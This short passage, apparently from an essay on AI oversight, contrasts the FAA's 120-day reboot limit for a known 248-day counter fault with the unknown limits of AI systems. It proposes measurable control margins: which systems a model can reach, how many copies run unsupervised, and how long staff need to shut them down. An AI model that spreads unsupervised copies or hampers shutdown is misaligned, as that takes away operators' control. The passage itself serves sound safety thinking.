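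The FAA could choose a limit of 120 days because it knew the counter ran out after 248 days. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for an AI. Operators who want a similar safety margin have to base it on things they can measure, such as which systems a model can reach, how many copies run without supervision and how long staff need to shut them all down.
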